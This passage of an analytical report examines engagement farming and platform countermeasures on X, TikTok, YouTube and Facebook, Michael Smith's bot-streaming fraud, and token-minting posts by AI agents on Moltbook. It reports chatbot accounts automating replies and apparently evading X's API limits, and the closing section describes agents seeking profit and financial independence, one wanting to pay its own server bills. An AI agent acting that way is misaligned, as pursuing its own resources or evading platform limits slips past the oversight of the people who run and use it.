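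According to Cubbins, a technology reporter, Bier called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots" and described this first step as closing the front door. But customers with Enterprise access can reply as before. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) notes that X advised firms that need to reply in bulk, such as for customer service, to consider upgrading to Enterprise. Software can also still publish ordinary posts.

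In April X raised the API price of a post with a link to $0.20, about 13 times the price of an ordinary post. The farming account in the earlier example made $0.50 a day, so it would lose money if it posted three links a day. X also removed follows, likes and quote posts from every self-serve plan. It had already removed likes and follows from the free plan the previous August.

These limits work without any detection, because the API rejects the request. They don't affect a program that operates the website through a browser as a person would. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid this, and accounts that do it risk permanent suspension, but X must first recognise that the account is automated. A farmer who switches to a browser also gives up the low cost and reliability of the API.

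In February X also introduced a rule on accounts not run by a human. X still permits bots that are disclosed as automated, and it tells developers to put an "Automated" label on the profile, name the operator in the biography and link the bot to an account that a person manages. A bot that uses AI to write replies needs X's prior written approval, and even then it may not pose as a human.

An honest autonomous agent can therefore have an account on X, but X won't pay for its posts because the current reward scheme excludes automated content. The agent may still be able to earn money from advertisers. Since June, software that posts through the API has been able to mark a post as a paid partnership, which X then labels as a paid promotion.

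### Income for the original author

X's formula still paid accounts for showing people someone else's work. In April 2026 X announced a system to identify the original creators of posts and reduce payouts to aggregators, the accounts that mostly repost other people's work. By July it was sending the income from copies to the original uploader even if the copier had added a watermark or an introduction. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that Bier said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts "this cycle".

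Redirecting the money instead of cancelling it gives the author a reason to welcome the system and report its mistakes. The copier loses the income either way. X hasn't explained how it decides who posted first. If it looks only at uploads to X, a farmer who takes a video from another platform and posts it before its maker does would count as the original uploader. X's rules forbid this, but to enforce them X would have to find the earlier copy on the other platform.

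The system also catches copies of popular text posts, though text is easier to disguise. X's rules give changing "a word or two" as an example of too small a change. A language model can change every word and keep the joke for about a hundredth of a cent. A rule against copying may therefore lead some farmers who had managed without models to start using them, which makes it harder to identify what they copied.

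At the same time, X acted against accounts that begged for engagement. Bier announced in July that X would remove an account from the programme if it solicited engagement three or more times, with posts such as "I'll follow everyone who replies". X would then consider suspending the account altogether. He said Grok, the AI system built into X, had become better at finding such posts. X dropped nearly 4,000 accounts from the programme that month.

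Six months after X stopped paying for replies, people were still asking for them. Presumably they believed that a busy thread would put their posts in more feeds, or they wanted followers for some other purpose. So removing replies from the formula had reduced their value to farmers but not eliminated it.

X has backed down from a change to its payment rules at least once. In March it proposed removing the incentive to post about other countries' politics, but Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users complained, according to Social Media Today. Users who earn money under a payment formula have a strong interest in keeping it, and some of those on X can reach Musk.

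### The purges

X removed many accounts while it was changing its payment rules. In October 2025, Bier announced that X had removed 1.7 million bots that posted reply spam. By March 2026 most of his team was working on spam, and on 9 April he said X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, as Social Media Today reports. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that had used chatbots to automate their replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (25 July 2026).

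These three numbers are hard to compare. At 208 a minute, or almost 300,000 a day, X would have removed the 1.7 million in under six days and the 42,000 in under three and a half hours. But the July figure covers one kind of bot, and Bier didn't say how long the April rate lasted. He also didn't specify until July that chatbots had written the replies, and many of the earlier bots may have posted stock phrases.

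A farmer also can't work out the chance of removal from the number of removals alone, because it depends on how many farming accounts exist. In the earlier example, an account stopped making a profit when its daily chance of removal reached 0.09. If X removes 300,000 farming accounts a day, the average account becomes unprofitable only if fewer than about 3.3 million exist. If there were 30 million, the daily chance would be 0.01 and farming would still be profitable.

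Before Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company estimated that fake profiles made up no more than 5% of its daily users, while Musk's team estimated that bots made up about 33% of profiles. Each side had an interest in its own estimate because Musk was trying to get out of the purchase.

Most of the 42,000 accounts posted about AI to attract paid promotion, according to posts by Bier that Search Engine Journal quotes. If he is right, they were not after X's own payments, so the January change took away nothing they were counting on. They were also still replying automatically five months after X restricted replies through the API, and X has not explained how they got around the restriction.

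An account doesn't need much outside income to be worth running. Over its average life of 50 days, the example account costs $7.50, including the set-up. One promotion at that price covers it. If only one account in a hundred ever gets an offer, the offer has to be worth $750, which a company might well pay for a recommendation from an account with a large and apparently expert following. (The operator also saves the price of a Premium subscription, unless it wants the better position in threads.)

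Bier could see things that outsiders can't, such as which accounts acted together, but motives are harder to observe than posting patterns. He may have inferred the motive from messages between the operators and advertisers, or only from the subject of the posts. He also said that 99.99% of spam on X was economically motivated, a figure too precise for anyone to know. In August X reported a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 posted content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. If those 200 were political and the rest were run for money, the political share was 0.1%, which is ten times what Bier's figure allows but still leaves nearly all of the network economically motivated.

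Bier also described a spammer who had changed his method 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. He said X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond, whereas at the old Twitter such a problem would "fester for months". If each method had lasted 12 to 18 hours, the spammer would have been active for 20 to 30 days out of about 180. The true figure is probably higher, because X had been slower to respond before.

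Removing accounts quickly does more harm to farmers who rely on X's payments than to those who make money in other ways. X pays every two weeks, so an account that lasts 18 hours would rarely collect anything from its reward scheme. This spammer's posts recommended a "great trader", and someone who sends readers to a trader can profit as soon as one of them is deceived.

X has not published its detection method or its error rates. It has some reason to keep the method secret, because farmers could use it to test their accounts before posting. Error rates would reveal much less. One user wrote that X had wrongly flagged his account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. If 1% of suspensions were mistakes, X would have been suspending 3,000 legitimate accounts a day at its April rate. Nobody outside the company can tell what the real share is, or how many farming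 accounts X misses.

### Hiding the thirty best-paid accounts

In June 2026 X hid its 30 best-paid accounts from 3% of its users to test whether those accounts were good for the platform. Those users then spent more time on X, and more of them used it each day.

X had paid those 30 accounts more than any others. Their posts had done well on the measure X was paying for, which by June was views by Premium subscribers in the main feed, yet the feed was more attractive without them. This is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

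A post can hold people's attention and still reduce the time they spend on X. In a hypothetical example, a user normally looks at 100 posts for ten seconds each, or 1,000 seconds in all. Then five posts from the best-paid accounts appear in her feed. They make her angry enough to look at each for 20 seconds, but she closes the app after 90 posts, having spent 5 × 20 + 85 × 10 = 950 seconds. Each of the five posts got twice the usual attention, but she spent 50 fewer seconds on X. A formula that counts views post by post can't detect this loss, because it comes from the posts she never reached.

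The test compared the hidden posts with whatever replaced them in the feed. It shows only that X had something better to show, not that the 30 accounts were worthless. If X chose the 3% of users at random, the comparison is fair for those users but less informative about a change for everyone. The other 97% still saw the accounts, replied to them and argued about them, and the accounts still had the income that kept them posting. Paying the accounts less would have changed what they and their imitators wrote, and the test could not measure that effect.

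The 30 best-paid accounts are also weak evidence about the thousands further down the list, because they are by definition extreme. The formula may have worked well enough for an account that earned $50 a month. The fault may instead have been in X's ranking algorithm, which decides which posts appear in the main feed. The top accounts earned so much because the algorithm showed their posts so often, and X could have changed the ranking and kept the payments the same.

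The result also doesn't show that any of the 30 were bots or used a language model, since a person who is good at provoking people could have the same effect. The experiment is indirect evidence about AI. It suggests that the formula paid for things X didn't want, and a model that writes whatever the formula rewards would produce more of them.

### Original Content Rewards

X stopped accepting new members to Creator Revenue Sharing on 7 August 2026 and closed it on 7 September. The next day it began to let existing members apply for its successor, the Original Content Rewards Program, but they had to meet the new requirements to join. Bier stepped down as head of product in August after just over a year and stayed on as an adviser, according to *Head of Product at X steps down* (Hutchinson, 2026).

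The new scheme still pays for views by Premium subscribers in the main feed. X calls these "qualified impressions" and doesn't count paid, promoted or artificially generated ones. The main difference is that the post must be original, which X defines as personally made by the creator and reflecting their own "voice, perspective, or expertise". Commentary on other people's work qualifies if it adds something.

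The June result may therefore also apply to the new scheme. The originality rule should remove much of the 30 best-paid accounts' income if they were mostly aggregators, but they could keep earning as before if they wrote their own posts and annoyed people with them.

The new entry threshold is 500,000 impressions, counting only verified users' views in the main feed, whereas the old scheme required 5 million impressions from any users. The new threshold will be harder to reach for the many accounts that get less than 10% of their impressions from verified users in the main feed. Fewer than 1% of X's users subscribe to Premium, according to Social Media Today. If subscribers used X only as much as everyone else, an account would need at least 50 million impressions in total to get 500,000 from subscribers. They probably use it a good deal more, so the true requirement is likely to be lower.

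The change severely affects accounts that rely on replies, because X no longer counts impressions on replies towards the required 500,000. Such an account could have reached the old threshold without writing a popular post of its own.

A group can still meet the unchanged requirement of 500 verified followers. If 501 subscribers all follow one another, each has 500 verified followers at no extra cost. The 500,000 impressions in 90 days are harder to arrange. To get them from 500 people, a member would need to post 1,000 times, or about 11 times a day, and every other member would have to see every post. If all members did this, each would have to scroll past more than 5,500 posts a day, which would take about an hour and a half at one second per post, and the ranking algorithm would have to put all of those posts in the feed. Under the 2024 rules, a few replies to each post would have earned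 something.

X also reviews each application within three business days and may refuse an account that meets every threshold. A rejected applicant can appeal once and must otherwise wait 90 days to apply again. If a farmer's accounts each had a 2% daily chance of removal, only about 16% of them would still exist after the wait.

It is also unclear whether the rule against automated content covers AI-generated images and video. X doesn't mention them there, but Social Media Today points out that a literal reading would include them. Another of X's rules suggests a looser reading. Since 3 March, X has suspended creators from payment for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them, and permanently if they do it again. X would hardly need to require disclosure if no AI-generated video could earn money.

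X has not published figures showing whether reply spam has fallen since September. A fall in total posts would not prove that spam had fallen. Posting had already declined before the change, from 500 million posts a day in 2023 to about 350 million according to a company prospectus in May 2026, and a stricter scheme could also discourage honest creators.

On 1 November Social Media Today reported another payment, the Video Kickstart Bonus. Creators whom X invites earn it by posting 15 short vertical videos on 15 different days within about a month (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). The videos must be the creator's own but may have appeared elsewhere first. Participants also get faster entry to Original Content Rewards.

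The bonus depends on the number of videos, not on how many people watch them. That removes any reason to buy views or beg for replies, but a script with a video generator could easily meet the target. To keep out accounts run by such scripts, X is relying on its own judgment of who deserves an invitation.

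## Generated video and the creator funds of TikTok, YouTube and Facebook

A few seconds of generated video can cost thousands of times as much as a short text post, so a farmer who moves into video needs larger rewards, which some channels seem to get. In late 2025 the video-editing software company Kapwing examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated video. Kapwing estimated their combined income at about $117 million a year, or $421,000 per channel (Dömös 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*).

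Kapwing chose the channels for their popularity, so its average describes successful channels. As an outsider, it also had to estimate what YouTube paid them. The AI Forensics study of TikTok included unsuccessful accounts as well as successful ones, and most of the accounts it covered could not have earned anything from TikTok.

### How the TikTok study found its accounts

Stanusch and colleagues used TikTok's recommendations to find the accounts. They opened a new TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI-generated videos from accounts they already knew. Then they scrolled through the For You feed, TikTok's personalised stream of recommended videos. They watched every AI-generated video to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds, which led TikTok to recommend more AI-generated videos. They repeated this on three days in July and August 2025, exported the viewing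 history and discarded any accounts that didn't post AI content.

The final set contained 383 semi-automated accounts. From 13 August to 13 September, an automated browser visited the profiles of 354 of them every day and recorded each account's videos, views and followers.

A feed trained in this way shows what TikTok is promoting at the time, but the researchers' early choices affected what they saw later. When they watched one kind of video to the end, TikTok showed them more of it, and they believe this is why so many of the accounts in their sample specialised in images of women's bodies. The Italian setting also affected the sample, since 22% of the accounts were in Italian. The proportions in the sample therefore can't be applied to TikTok as a whole.

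### What the accounts posted

The 354 accounts had published 43,798 posts and collected more than 4.5 billion views. According to the study's summary, all of these posts date from the 31 days of monitoring, but the results section gives only 9,898 for that period. The smaller number is much more plausible, because 43,798 posts in 31 days would average about four a day per account, and the study elsewhere gives an average of about one a day for active accounts.

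During the month, 205 accounts posted something, 123 posted nothing, and 26 ended with fewer videos than they started with because TikTok or the operator had deleted some. Only 61 accounts posted more than once a day, although one posted 70 videos in a single day.

Views were distributed even more unevenly. The ten most-viewed accounts together drew 346 million views in the month. One of the busiest accounts posted 186 videos averaging 2,442 views, and another posted 167 averaging 915.

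The most-viewed accounts mostly posted cute material, such as toddlers and animals, along with some clickbait stories. Five of the ten busiest accounts posted sexualised images of women or girls, some of whom looked like children. Others posted fake news reports with the logos of real broadcasters, or racist and antisemitic caricatures. TikTok prohibits much of this, yet one account that posted antisemitic videos lasted for more than a month and drew almost 1.5 million views with 23 posts. Its operator may not have had any political aim, since the researchers saw new accounts emerge to exploit whatever trend was spreading, hateful or trivial.

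TikTok also requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos. Stanusch and colleagues checked about 25,000 posts from accounts that posted only AI content and found that 55% had no label. Creators had disclosed the use of AI on 42%, and TikTok had added its own label to 1.4%. They found no relevant correlation between labels and reach, so operators apparently had little to lose by labelling their posts, but only 38 of them labelled every post.

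The study estimates that TikTok's detection of AI content is 95% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts. TikTok had apparently marked 293 of these posts as not AI-generated, almost as many as the 347 it had labelled correctly. It has since expanded its labelling and user education, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*

By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts had become unreachable. The researchers had found the last of the 383 on 4 August, so the accounts disappeared at no more than about 0.2% a day, even slower than the 0.3% a day they recorded during the monitored month.

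### Why TikTok would have paid so few of them

Only 62 of the 354 accounts met TikTok's thresholds and had made a video longer than a minute. Stanusch and colleagues estimated from the accounts' metrics that 13% of the videos qualified for payment. Even that is probably too high, because each video must also last at least a minute, reach 1,000 views and have a high resolution, and the vast majority lasted five to eight seconds.

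Video generators produced clips of about that length, up to roughly ten seconds, so an operator had to generate and join at least six to fill a minute. The table shows what this would cost at prices the researchers collected in autumn 2025. The last column assumes that TikTok pays an invented rate of $0.50 per thousand qualified views.

| Generator | Price per second | One short clip | One minute | Views needed to cover one minute |
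|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | $0.40 | $3.20 for 8 seconds | $24.00 | 48,000 |
| Kling 2.5 (Kuaishou) | $0.28 | $1.40 for 5 seconds | $16.80 | 33,600 |
| Veo 3 Fast (Google) | $0.15 | $1.20 for 8 seconds | $9.00 | 18,000 |
| Hailuo 02 (Minimax) | $0.10 | $0.60 for 6 seconds | $6.00 | 12,000 |
| Wan 2.5 Fast (Alibaba) | $0.08 | $0.40 for 5 seconds | $4.80 | 9,600 |

At that rate, the account that averaged 2,442 views would earn at most $1.22 per video, about a quarter of the cost of the cheapest minute of video. An operator could still profit if one video in a hundred did extremely well, but would first have to pay to make the other 99.

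Stanusch and colleagues also estimated that operators spent $8,100 to $25,800 on 10,289 videos whose length matched a generator's standard output, or about $0.79 to $2.51 per video. The account in the earlier profit example made $0.50 a day, so it would lose money on one such video a day no matter how rarely the platform removed accounts. Many operators probably spent less, because Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora generated videos for free at the time.

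Some reached a minute with little extra work by telling the same story twice. Generators often return several versions of a clip for one prompt so that the user can choose the best. In one 70-second TikTok video, children fall into a hole, cement buries them and a cat comes to the rescue. The story takes 35 seconds, and the video then repeats it with different versions of the same scenes.

TikTok presumably set the minimum length to encourage more substantial videos, but this operator reached it by using footage that would otherwise have been discarded. This may not have paid very well, because TikTok also considers originality and play duration, and many viewers must have stopped watching when the video showed the children falling into the hole a second time.

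Operators also looked for sponsors. Twelve accounts carried advertisements or sponsored posts, and some of these accounts did not disclose them. Some accounts used a single invented character who wrote in the first person, like a human influencer. Two others sold their own products or merchandise.

Yapper, one of the AI tools that other accounts promoted, supplies ready-made prompts for videos meant to go viral, and its website displays reviews from customers whose income supposedly rose. Stanusch and colleagues looked up three of the reviewers and found that two advertised Yapper in their own profiles. People who promote these tools have a reason to exaggerate what AI video earns, which may help explain why so many operators kept trying for rewards that few could collect.

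### Facebook's bonus for pictures

Facebook's invitation-only Performance Bonus used to pay creators for engagement with photos and text as well as video. In August 2024 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were collecting bonuses with bizarre AI-generated pictures. They had learned how from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. A generated picture costs far less than a minute of video, so these operators could afford many more failures than someone trying to qualify on TikTok.

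In October 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would merge the bonus with two advertising schemes into a single programme, Facebook Content Monetization, which also covered photos and text posts. In July 2025 Meta said that accounts which repeatedly reused other people's work would reach fewer people and temporarily lose access to payments. That rule did little about the pictures 404 Media had described, because a newly generated picture isn't a copy of anyone's post.

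### YouTube's rule against repetition

YouTube refuses to pay for repetitive content as well as copied content. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and clarified that it includes mass-produced videos. The policy allows AI-generated material unless the creator makes it from generic templates without adding "original, authentic insights or perspective". According to YouTube, a channel can earn money if the average viewer can clearly tell that its content differs from video to video.

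Many of the TikTok accounts would fail this test. Stanusch and colleagues classed 233 of the 354 as accounts that kept posting the same type of video with slight variations. But an operator can ask a language model for a hundred different stories at almost no cost, so the rule works best against farmers who make little effort to vary their videos.

In July 2026 YouTube renamed the policy again, to "generic or repetitive content". Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists the three kinds of video that it now describes:

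- Generic or repetitive videos, such as those that put the same characters in the same situation again and again with the same outcome.
- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress or a string of unrelated AI clips meant to shock.
- Videos in which an AI character poses as a human expert on health, law, money or politics.

A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the new wording was "not a new policy" and that the rules on payment had not changed, so the wording alone gives no reason to expect less farming. Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, instead presented it as a decisive move to cut off money for low-quality AI material.

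The category of off-putting videos is the closest to a direct judgment of a video's worth. It covers videos that appear to exist only to surprise people into watching, and an honest creator may struggle to predict how a reviewer will apply it to a strange but sincere film.

YouTube judges each channel as a whole and can stop all of its payments because of some of its videos, which makes human review practical. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. But only about 3 million creators belong to YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, and 250 people could check all of their channels once a year at ten minutes each. YouTube's reviewers already work roughly this way, looking at a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and the videos that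 account for most of its watch time.

The penalties also make it riskier to run many channels. YouTube can withhold a channel's earnings, or delay payment by up to 90 days while it investigates. For serious misconduct, it can stop payments to all of a person's channels, including new ones.

Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube terminated 16 channels in January 2026, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Those views equal about 7% of the 63 billion on the channels Kapwing had counted. The terminated channels averaged almost 300 million views each, so any in the payment programme had probably earned a good deal before YouTube acted. The number of terminations is weak evidence about small channels, which get less attention from reviewers and journalists.

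In August YouTube announced a change in how it counts views. Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reports that some creators feared a deluge of AI slop as a result. Their fear would be reasonable if the new method counted briefer views, because that would favour channels that put out many short clips.

### Faceless channels and hired faces

Many people make videos without appearing in them, perhaps because they value their privacy or prefer to show maps or drawings. Farmers also tend to make faceless videos, since a voice-over with generated pictures is easy to automate. Constantin reports complaints from faceless creators that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. TechNews' *YouTube 加強審核 AI 垃圾內容，不露臉創作者慘遭池魚之殃* (2026) describes stricter treatment of all faceless videos, including those that people make entirely by hand.

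YouTube's written rules give the complaint some support. They list videos that mainly feature the uploader as an example of acceptable content. A creator who reuses other people's material can qualify by appearing on screen or by explaining what they added. Faceless creators can still explain their additions, but creators who appear on camera can prove authorship more easily.

It's much less clear that the algorithm penalises channels for being faceless. AI-generated videos compete for the same viewers, so a human who narrates history over old photographs would lose views even if YouTube had changed nothing. Viewers who have seen a lot of AI-generated material may also have begun to skip anything that resembles it. YouTube could separate these explanations by comparing faceless and on-camera channels on the same subject before and after a change to the algorithm. Outsiders mostly have creators'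 own reports, which probably overrepresent channels that lost views, because creators whose views went up have no reason to complain.

YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. Viewers' opinions are closer than view counts to what YouTube wants to know, because people often watch videos they later regret watching. But viewers may mistake a calm narrator for a synthetic voice, and the survey would then repeat the error that faceless creators complain about. Some critics worry that Google, YouTube's owner, will use the ratings to train its own video generators.

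A real person on camera may be reading a script written with AI. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, describe a network of channels on which paid actors posed as independent political commentators. The business behind the network produced their scripts with the help of AI, and the channels earned advertising money by provoking partisan anger. YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that the news site Semafor had named.

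A reviewer who looked for a human on screen would have approved every one of these videos. YouTube acted only after Semafor and two outside researchers had exposed the network, which suggests that YouTube's own checks had missed it. The channels misled viewers about who was speaking to them and why, which is a better reason for YouTube to act than their use of AI.

### Michael Smith's audience of bots

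Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots rather than deceiving real people as the ghost creators did. He bought AI-made songs, put them on streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and had bots play them to collect the royalties. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum sentence was five years. Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

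The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), gives the fullest description of his method. Smith's plea covered a single count and there was no trial, so some details remain allegations. According to the indictment, he bought thousands of email addresses and paid people to open streaming accounts with them, at times keeping as many as 10,000 active. He used family plans because they cost less per user, paid with debit cards issued in invented names, and hid that all the accounts were running from his home.

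In October 2017 he estimated how much this could earn. He had 1,040 bot accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes. That made 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, he would earn about $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

Each bot could therefore bring in about $95 a month, far more than the cost of a place on a family plan. The services charged a fixed price for unlimited listening but divided royalties by the number of streams, so a subscriber who played music constantly could send an artist much more money than the subscription brought in. The difference came out of other musicians' royalties. Smith later expanded the scheme. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about four times the rate he had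 calculated in 2017.

Smith needed AI because he didn't have enough songs. His bots' 661,440 daily streams would have come to more than 6,600 plays per song if spread over 100 songs by unknown artists, but fewer than seven if spread over 100,000. In December 2018, he wrote that "we need to get a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. The head of an AI music company soon began sending him thousands of songs a week, with random letters and numbers as file names. Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as Calm Baseball.

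An engagement farmer on TikTok has to make videos that people will watch, whereas Smith's songs hardly needed to be good because no one was listening to them. His supplier called the songs "instant music". Quality still had some use, since the supplier's later, better songs were less likely to arouse suspicion.

The services and distributors had noticed him early, but detection did little good because each company could only remove him from its own catalogue. One distributor warned him in March 2018 that a song showed signs of fake streaming. In October, after several services had reported him, the distributor told him it would remove his releases. He denied everything and found other distributors, and according to the indictment the scheme ran until 2024. He obtained more than $10 million.

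Smith's crime was lying about the listeners, and he would have committed it even if he had written every song himself. If real people had chosen to play his AI-made songs, he would have been entitled to the royalties. An operator whose generated videos attract real viewers may break a platform's rules and lose the income, but a prosecutor would have no fake audience to cite. The income is also becoming less secure. In December 2026, YouTube said it was excluding tracks made entirely by AI from the money it pays out of music subscriptions (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*), and the exclusion applies even if people enjoy the songs.

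Some operators may combine a real audience with a fake one. During the month of monitoring, 51 of the TikTok accounts lost followers, and 19 lost more than 100 each. Stanusch and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have removed fake followers from these 19. Bought followers earn nothing directly, but 10,000 of them would get an account past the first threshold for payment, and its operator could then be paid for views by real people.

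## Agents that mint tokens on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an account could earn crypto tokens by posting, even if nobody viewed, liked or answered the post, whereas Michael Smith was paid only after his bots played a song.

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Only agents are meant to post there, while people watch. Like Reddit, it has topic communities, called submolts, where accounts post, comment on each other's posts and vote on them. Each account also has karma, which *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) describes as a cumulative reputation score.

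*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. The agent runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. One file describes the agent's personality. Another, supplied by Moltbook, contains instructions for using the site and suggested subjects for posts. A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals of at least four hours. The agent then reads the feed, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again.

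Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The deal brought Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into Meta's AI research unit, and the companies did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Dada reports in *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* that existing users could keep using the site, though perhaps only temporarily. The site was still running late in the year. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

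### How a post becomes tokens

To mint a token is to create new units of it and claim them. MBC-20 is a set of rules for doing this through Moltbook posts. Outside developers introduced it, not Moltbook. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, gives a typical post in full:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

A minting command names the protocol, the operation, the token and the amount, such as 100 CLAW. Someone must first deploy the token with a similar command that sets its symbol and maximum supply. An agent then publishes the minting command as an ordinary post. An indexer, a program that runs outside Moltbook, reads the post and credits the tokens to the agent. Another command links the agent to a crypto wallet, and the tokens can then move to a public blockchain.

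The developers modelled MBC-20 on a Bitcoin scheme. According to *BRC-20* (2023), a mint command in that scheme increases the minter's balance only if the token exists, the amount is within the limit for one mint, and the total stays within the maximum supply. The MBC-20 indexer presumably makes similar checks, none of which concerns the quality of the post or whether it has any readers. Bitcoin's transaction fees also discourage people from minting worthless tokens, but Moltbook has no such fees.

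A supply limit gives operators a reason to hurry. If a hypothetical token had a maximum of 21 million units and paid 100 per post, the first 210,000 posts would use up the supply and later ones would earn nothing. An operator with a thousand accounts can claim a larger share before then, and a short script is enough to do it because the command stays the same.

Nobody has shown how much money the minters made. According to Ning Li, a coin associated with Moltbook rose 1,800%, so operators had some reason to hope for a profit. Ayan counts posts and at least 29 tokens but doesn't estimate what anyone earned from them.

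### How much of Moltbook was minting

Ayan collected posts through Moltbook's API from 27 January to 29 March 2026. The dataset contains 2.19 million of the 2.36 million posts that Moltbook had reported by the end of that period.

After looking through the most common posts by hand, Ayan built a filter that searches posts for fixed patterns. It picks out MBC-20 commands, commands that launch new tokens, and wallet registrations, which contain a token symbol, a wallet address and a signature. Ayan calls these transactional and treats everything else as conversation.

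| | Transactional | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,378,864 (62.8%) | 815,779 (37.2%) |
| Accounts that posted only this kind | 109,959 | 56,417 |
| Median length | 78 characters | 630 characters |
| Posts with at least one comment | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 1.33 | 11.54 |
| Posts on 9 February, the busiest day | 356,484 | 14,737 |

Such a filter can count a discussion of MBC-20 as a minting command, and it misses commands in formats that Ayan didn't list. Ayan describes the remaining error as small but gives no rate. The difference in comments supports this judgment, since the filter doesn't use comments.

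Only 6,362 accounts, or 3.6%, published both minting and conversational posts. Of the 6,142 with usable dates, 58% minted first. Platform-wide trends could explain much of this imbalance. Minting surged in early February and then mostly stopped, while conversation grew more steadily, so an account that did both would tend to have minted first even if neither activity led to the other.

Earlier researchers had found similar material in smaller samples. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days into groups with similar meaning. Three of the ten largest groups, 643 posts in all, consisted of formulaic token commands, some mixed with appeals for votes in a hackathon (a programming contest). Another 193 posts were mostly identity checks for a trading site. One title, in which a character called MizukiAI asked for help with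 her dream, appeared 413 times, which Price and colleagues consider consistent with a coordinated campaign. Ning Li found a group of 118 identical posts that offered "Karma for Karma", a trade in votes.

Price and colleagues write that nearly a third of the posts they could group were boilerplate. By their counts, the 836 boilerplate posts are nearly a third of the posts in the ten largest groups, but only 12% of the posts in all the groups. Their data also end on 8 February, the day before minting peaked, and cover only part of the site. The dataset in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) already had 122,438 posts by 4 February.

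Posting a lot seems to have done little to increase an account's influence. In a sample of 3,050 posts, Ting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between an account's number of posts and its number of followers, and 0.43 between its karma and its followers. Squaring these figures shows that post counts account for about 6% of the variation in followers and karma for about 18%. Ting and colleagues conclude that agents have learned to filter out noise, but the correlation could also be weak simply because agents rarely follow anyone. The indexer pays minting accounts the same whether or not they have followers or karma.

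### What the counts measure

The number of posts on Moltbook mainly reflects how often software claimed tokens, rather than how much agents had to say to one another. Minting also distorts other site-wide statistics. The median post has 107 characters, which is typical of neither minting commands nor conversational posts. Only 28% of all posts received a comment, but most conversational posts did.

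A few accounts also dominate the comments. In Ayan's data, 3,504 posts (0.16%) attracted more than half of the comments, and most of the replies in those threads are short, formulaic ones from a few bots. In Ning Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Ning Li infers that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which is weak evidence against this.

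Votes have the same problem. Price and colleagues found one post with 886,840 upvotes, five times the number of accounts that Ayan saw post or comment in two months. If each account voted only once, at least 80% of those votes came from accounts that Ayan never saw post or comment.

Even when minting posts are removed and only conversational posts are counted, just 2.69% of the links between accounts are mutual. An earlier study that had not removed minting found 19.7% for the first three and a half days. Ayan nevertheless suggests that minting helps to explain why earlier researchers found so little mutual exchange between agents.

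### Did the agents go after the tokens?

Li, Ma and colleagues classed 18% of the English-language posts on Moltbook as token and market activity, which includes minting. They interpret the platform's economic activity as something the agents pursued, and describe agents seeking profit and financial independence. One agent wrote that it wanted to be "the first agent to pay my own server bills".

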